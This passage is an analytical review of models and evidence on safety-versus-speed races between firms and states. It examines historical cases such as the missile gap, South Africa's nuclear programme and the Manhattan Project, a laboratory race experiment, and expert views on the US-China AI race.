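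Pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, future profits are discounted at a rate of 3, and a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. At a hazard rate of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61. At 0.7 it is only about 0.20, because the firms have less to fear from a race and so a smaller head start is enough to tempt them. With any delay at all, it also remains possible that both firms race.

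Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest that AI companies host outside evaluators, such as staff from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which assesses the risks of advanced AI models.

This is consistent with the finding that public information can make a race more dangerous when states choose only once. In that case, news that a rival is close gives a state a reason to cut corners, and the rival can't punish it afterwards. In a continuing race, the same news can show that the rival has kept to the agreed pace. Whether disclosure helps or harms can therefore depend on whether the competitors have an agreement to protect.

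Applying the result to states takes some care. The firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster and can both keep earning while they advance side by side. States in the other models want a decisive military advantage and may regard a rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to AI competition between the United States and China, but they do not model it. The model also assumes that hidden capabilities are harmless until a firm deploys them, so it leaves out accidents during secret development, a central concern with biological weapons research.

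## Historical cases and a laboratory race

There are two kinds of evidence on whether competitors behave as the models predict: past races between states, and an experiment in which people raced each other for money. Most of the historical cases come from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who sort four races by what the competitors knew and how far apart they were:

| Race | What states knew | Gap | Risk | What the rating rests on |
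|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet missile race | Private | Large | High | A rapid American build-up |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low | No rival started a programme in response |
| Space race | Public | Small | High | The United States sped up its satellite programme |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low | Most states did not pursue the bomb |

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases' fit with the model does not test it. They also measure risk differently in each case, and none of the outcomes in the last column directly measures the chance of a disaster.

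### The missile race

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the United States rushed to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it might have held back if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims.

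But the claims were false. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and the United States never had fewer than its rival. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed. The large gap in the table therefore existed only in American estimates, and the United States was actually ahead.

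This doesn't match any of the model's information cases. Even under private information, states in the model know the range a rival's capability could fall in. American analysts had specific beliefs that were badly wrong, and they disagreed with each other. In late 1957 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, while the Air Force expected 500. In April 1960, according to a declassified account published by the US Department of Defense, a group of analysts reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site. The official estimate at the time projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960.

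The disagreement lasted partly because nobody could rule out the worst case. Day's *Of myths and missiles* says that definitive proof came only from a satellite mission in late 1961. High estimates also suited the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and puts more weight on the shock of Soviet progress in missiles and space flight. The agency had its own reputation to defend, but its account illustrates how a government can contain several competing views of a rival, whereas the models give each state only one.

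A mistaken fear of being behind also can't explain why the United States kept building missiles once it knew it was ahead. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' own figures, it had 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four when it discovered its mistake in 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965, though some of the added missiles may have followed from decisions made during the scare.

Besides, a country can build more missiles without making each one less safe. Stafford and colleagues give a better Cold War example of a safety-performance tradeoff. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with Washington, although he knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

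### South Africa's bomb

None of South Africa's nuclear weapons was thermonuclear, a type that gets much of its power from nuclear fusion. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly write that the country assembled its first thermonuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the designs for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1993, reports in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that all the completed devices were simple gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of uranium into another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* also lists them as gun-type weapons. The 1979 device was only for a test explosion, and South Africa finished most of its usable weapons in 1988 and 1989.

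The programme was not well hidden either. A Soviet satellite found the test site in the Kalahari desert on 30 July 1977, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Resources on South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. The United States also detected the preparations, and South Africa called off the test. Secrecy was only part of the strategy. Kelley describes a plan to deter attack by keeping other countries guessing at first, then to tell the United States about the weapons, and finally to test one.

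It is also hard to see why the gap counts as small. The only adversaries Emery-Xu and colleagues name are the two superpowers, and both were far ahead of South Africa.

Even so, Kelley's account contains better evidence of caution than theirs. In about 1982 a test with a dummy weapon revealed a serious safety defect, and South Africa completed no more devices until 1988 while engineers worked on the problem. Their eventual solution kept the gun barrel out of line until four seconds before detonation, so that an accident could not drive the uranium together. Staff also stored the two halves of each bomb in separate vaults.

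South Africa therefore gave up about six years of production for safety while fighting a war in Angola. But Kelley takes the delay as a sign that the bombs were not vital to the war, since they were poorly suited to fighting scattered troops in open country. In the models' terms, South Africa may have been careful because it had little to gain by hurrying, so the case provides little evidence about the effect of private information.

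Secrecy may even have made the program less safe. After the embarrassment of 1977, the government moved weapons work from the civilian nuclear agency to an arms manufacturer with stricter security. The new staff were mostly engineers, and they did not inherit the agency's knowledge of nuclear physics. Kelley recalls that the engineer in charge of assembly misunderstood what could set off an accidental chain reaction.

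### The space race and the treaty

The space race fits the model better, because news of a rival's progress clearly led the United States to speed up. Eisenhower had not made the American satellite programme a priority, but he changed course after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. One American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January.

There is less evidence that the United States gave up safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it spent more than 4% of its federal budget on its space agency from 1964 to 1966, which shows effort but not recklessness. They concede in a footnote that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. Their example of a tragedy, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. Which country was ahead, and by how much, is also open to dispute, since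 American Heritage argues that the United States was winning the early space race.

The space and missile races are also not separate pieces of evidence. They involved the same two states in the same years, and Sputnik helped create the fear of a missile gap. The same launch therefore influenced both the space race, a case of public information with a small gap, and the missile race, a case of private information with a large one.

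Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that states develop technology safely when they know they are far behind. They argue that racing would have been futile for most states because everyone knew how large the gap was. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to, while North Korea, which had more hostile relations, went ahead.

States had other reasons to stay out. They risked retaliation if they pursued a bomb, and the treaty offered them civilian technology if they didn't. The model includes neither incentive, and it assumes both states have already entered the race, so it can't explain a decision not to compete.

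The model also doesn't predict that a distant laggard will be careful. The laggard can take fewer precautions as the gap widens, in which case only the leader makes the race safer. The treaty case may support the broader claim that wide, visible gaps discourage competition, but that claim comes from outside the model.

### The atomic bomb

Both of the later papers use the race for the atomic bomb, the historical case closest to the kind of danger they describe. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to argue that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident. American spending rose sharply,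 reaching 0.4% of national output by 1944, and in 1945 the United States tested a bomb despite Teller's earlier fear that one might ignite the atmosphere.

This sequence is consistent with the model, but several things changed at once. The United States entered the war in December 1941, which gave it another reason to hurry. Publishing results is also a poor measure of safety, because scientists can keep their work secret and still take every precaution against accidents.

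The July 1945 test is a weaker example than it seems, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. Fear of a German bomb cannot have been the immediate reason for accepting the risk, though it may have started the project and given it momentum. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become likely. The models cannot represent this, because their competitors take risks only while they have a rival to beat.

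The case does show how information could have helped. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. (Emery-Xu and colleagues place this remark in a letter to President Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.) If American leaders had known how far ahead they were, they could have been more cautious.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet biological weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people or more. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this accident out of their table and wrongly date it to 1982, but it is even closer to what the models describe. They report that Soviet biologists said fear of American progress had led them to put performance ahead of safety. This at least connects competition with reduced safety in a programme that had a deadly accident, although it does not show that competition caused the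 leak.

### A race in the laboratory

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving every competitor the same rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them as rival technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

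A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers did not face this risk. If both players always chose Safe, they could expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, but 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

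Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected less Unsafe play at 90% risk than at 60%, but from the second round onwards participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. They also expected people's preference for riskier gambles in a separate task to be linked, in either direction, to how often they chose Unsafe, but found no clear relationship. After seeing the early results, they added a 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so people did respond to a large enough difference in risk.

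The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han designed after their original predictions failed. Participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means that a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 for a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position. But in the regression planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057), so part of the pattern may come from differences between pairs rather than from players copying each other.

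The evidence on falling behind is weaker. The same full analysis gives a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048) for each step a player was ahead, but this applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. Adding the paper's interaction terms gives the estimates for the other situations:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
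| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

So among people who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to play it again. The result for the first row is also fragile, because it loses statistical significance when the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113) and is not significant in the planned regression (p = 0.064).

One reason for the mixed results may be that players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals. People who liked taking risks therefore tended to be in front, which could hide a tendency for the same player to take more risks when behind. The experiment can't separate the effect of a player's position from their taste for risk, because nobody assigned players to lead or lag.

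Stafford, Trager and Dafoe predict that a laggard will gamble when enmity is high and its technology works well enough. The experiment gives this tentative support at best. Both players always had the same options, unlike the leader and laggard in the model. The harm was also private, but that matters less because the prediction holds for private harm too. A bigger difference is that losers faced no danger, so a player who was far behind had little to lose by continuing to take risks.

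The experiment did not test the predictions about information, because the players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk. It also had no group that played without a rival. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe because it paid more each round rather than because they were competing.

Older experiments offer some general support. In their review of research on contests, Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants often take more risks when they are unlikely to win. But the effect depends on the rules and on participants' earlier results, and few of these experiments involve a repeated race in which risky moves increase both speed and accumulated danger.

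### Where the AI race fits

The capability gap in today's AI race between the United States and China is hard to measure. Comparing the models that companies have released would miss any stronger ones they keep to themselves. Stafford and colleagues add that a state's capability depends on its engineers, computer hardware and data, and on how well it can put AI to use. They point to American restrictions on chip exports in 2022 as an attempt to gain a lead. In their model, a wider gap could make the race either safer or more dangerous.

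Experts disagree about whether more openness would help. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. The missile gap supports her concern about misjudgement. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because rivalry already leads companies to cut corners. His view is closer to the models, in which openness can make a close race more dangerous.

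Openness may be hard to achieve in any case. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI systems often work the same way, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. This suggests states will have to act on partial and possibly mistaken information about each other.

Another contributor, James Fearon, argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or defend itself completely against them. If he is right, coming second would be less disastrous than many people fear, so enmity would be lower and both states would have less reason to skimp on safety. But Karl Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong.

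Fearon is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. That danger could come from any widely available system, including one built by the eventual loser of the race. This case therefore resembles the version of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model in which both competitors' safety matters.

Decisiveness is harder to judge. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid and certain progress could lead states to take needless risks. They relied partly on a 2022 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all job tasks by 2060. That timeline now looks far too slow. In 2025, Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

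Even when progress is fast, a lead may be worth little if the laggard can match each advance before the leader turns it into a lasting advantage. The warning against hype therefore still applies to states that assume a small lead will settle the race, even if they are right that AI is advancing quickly.
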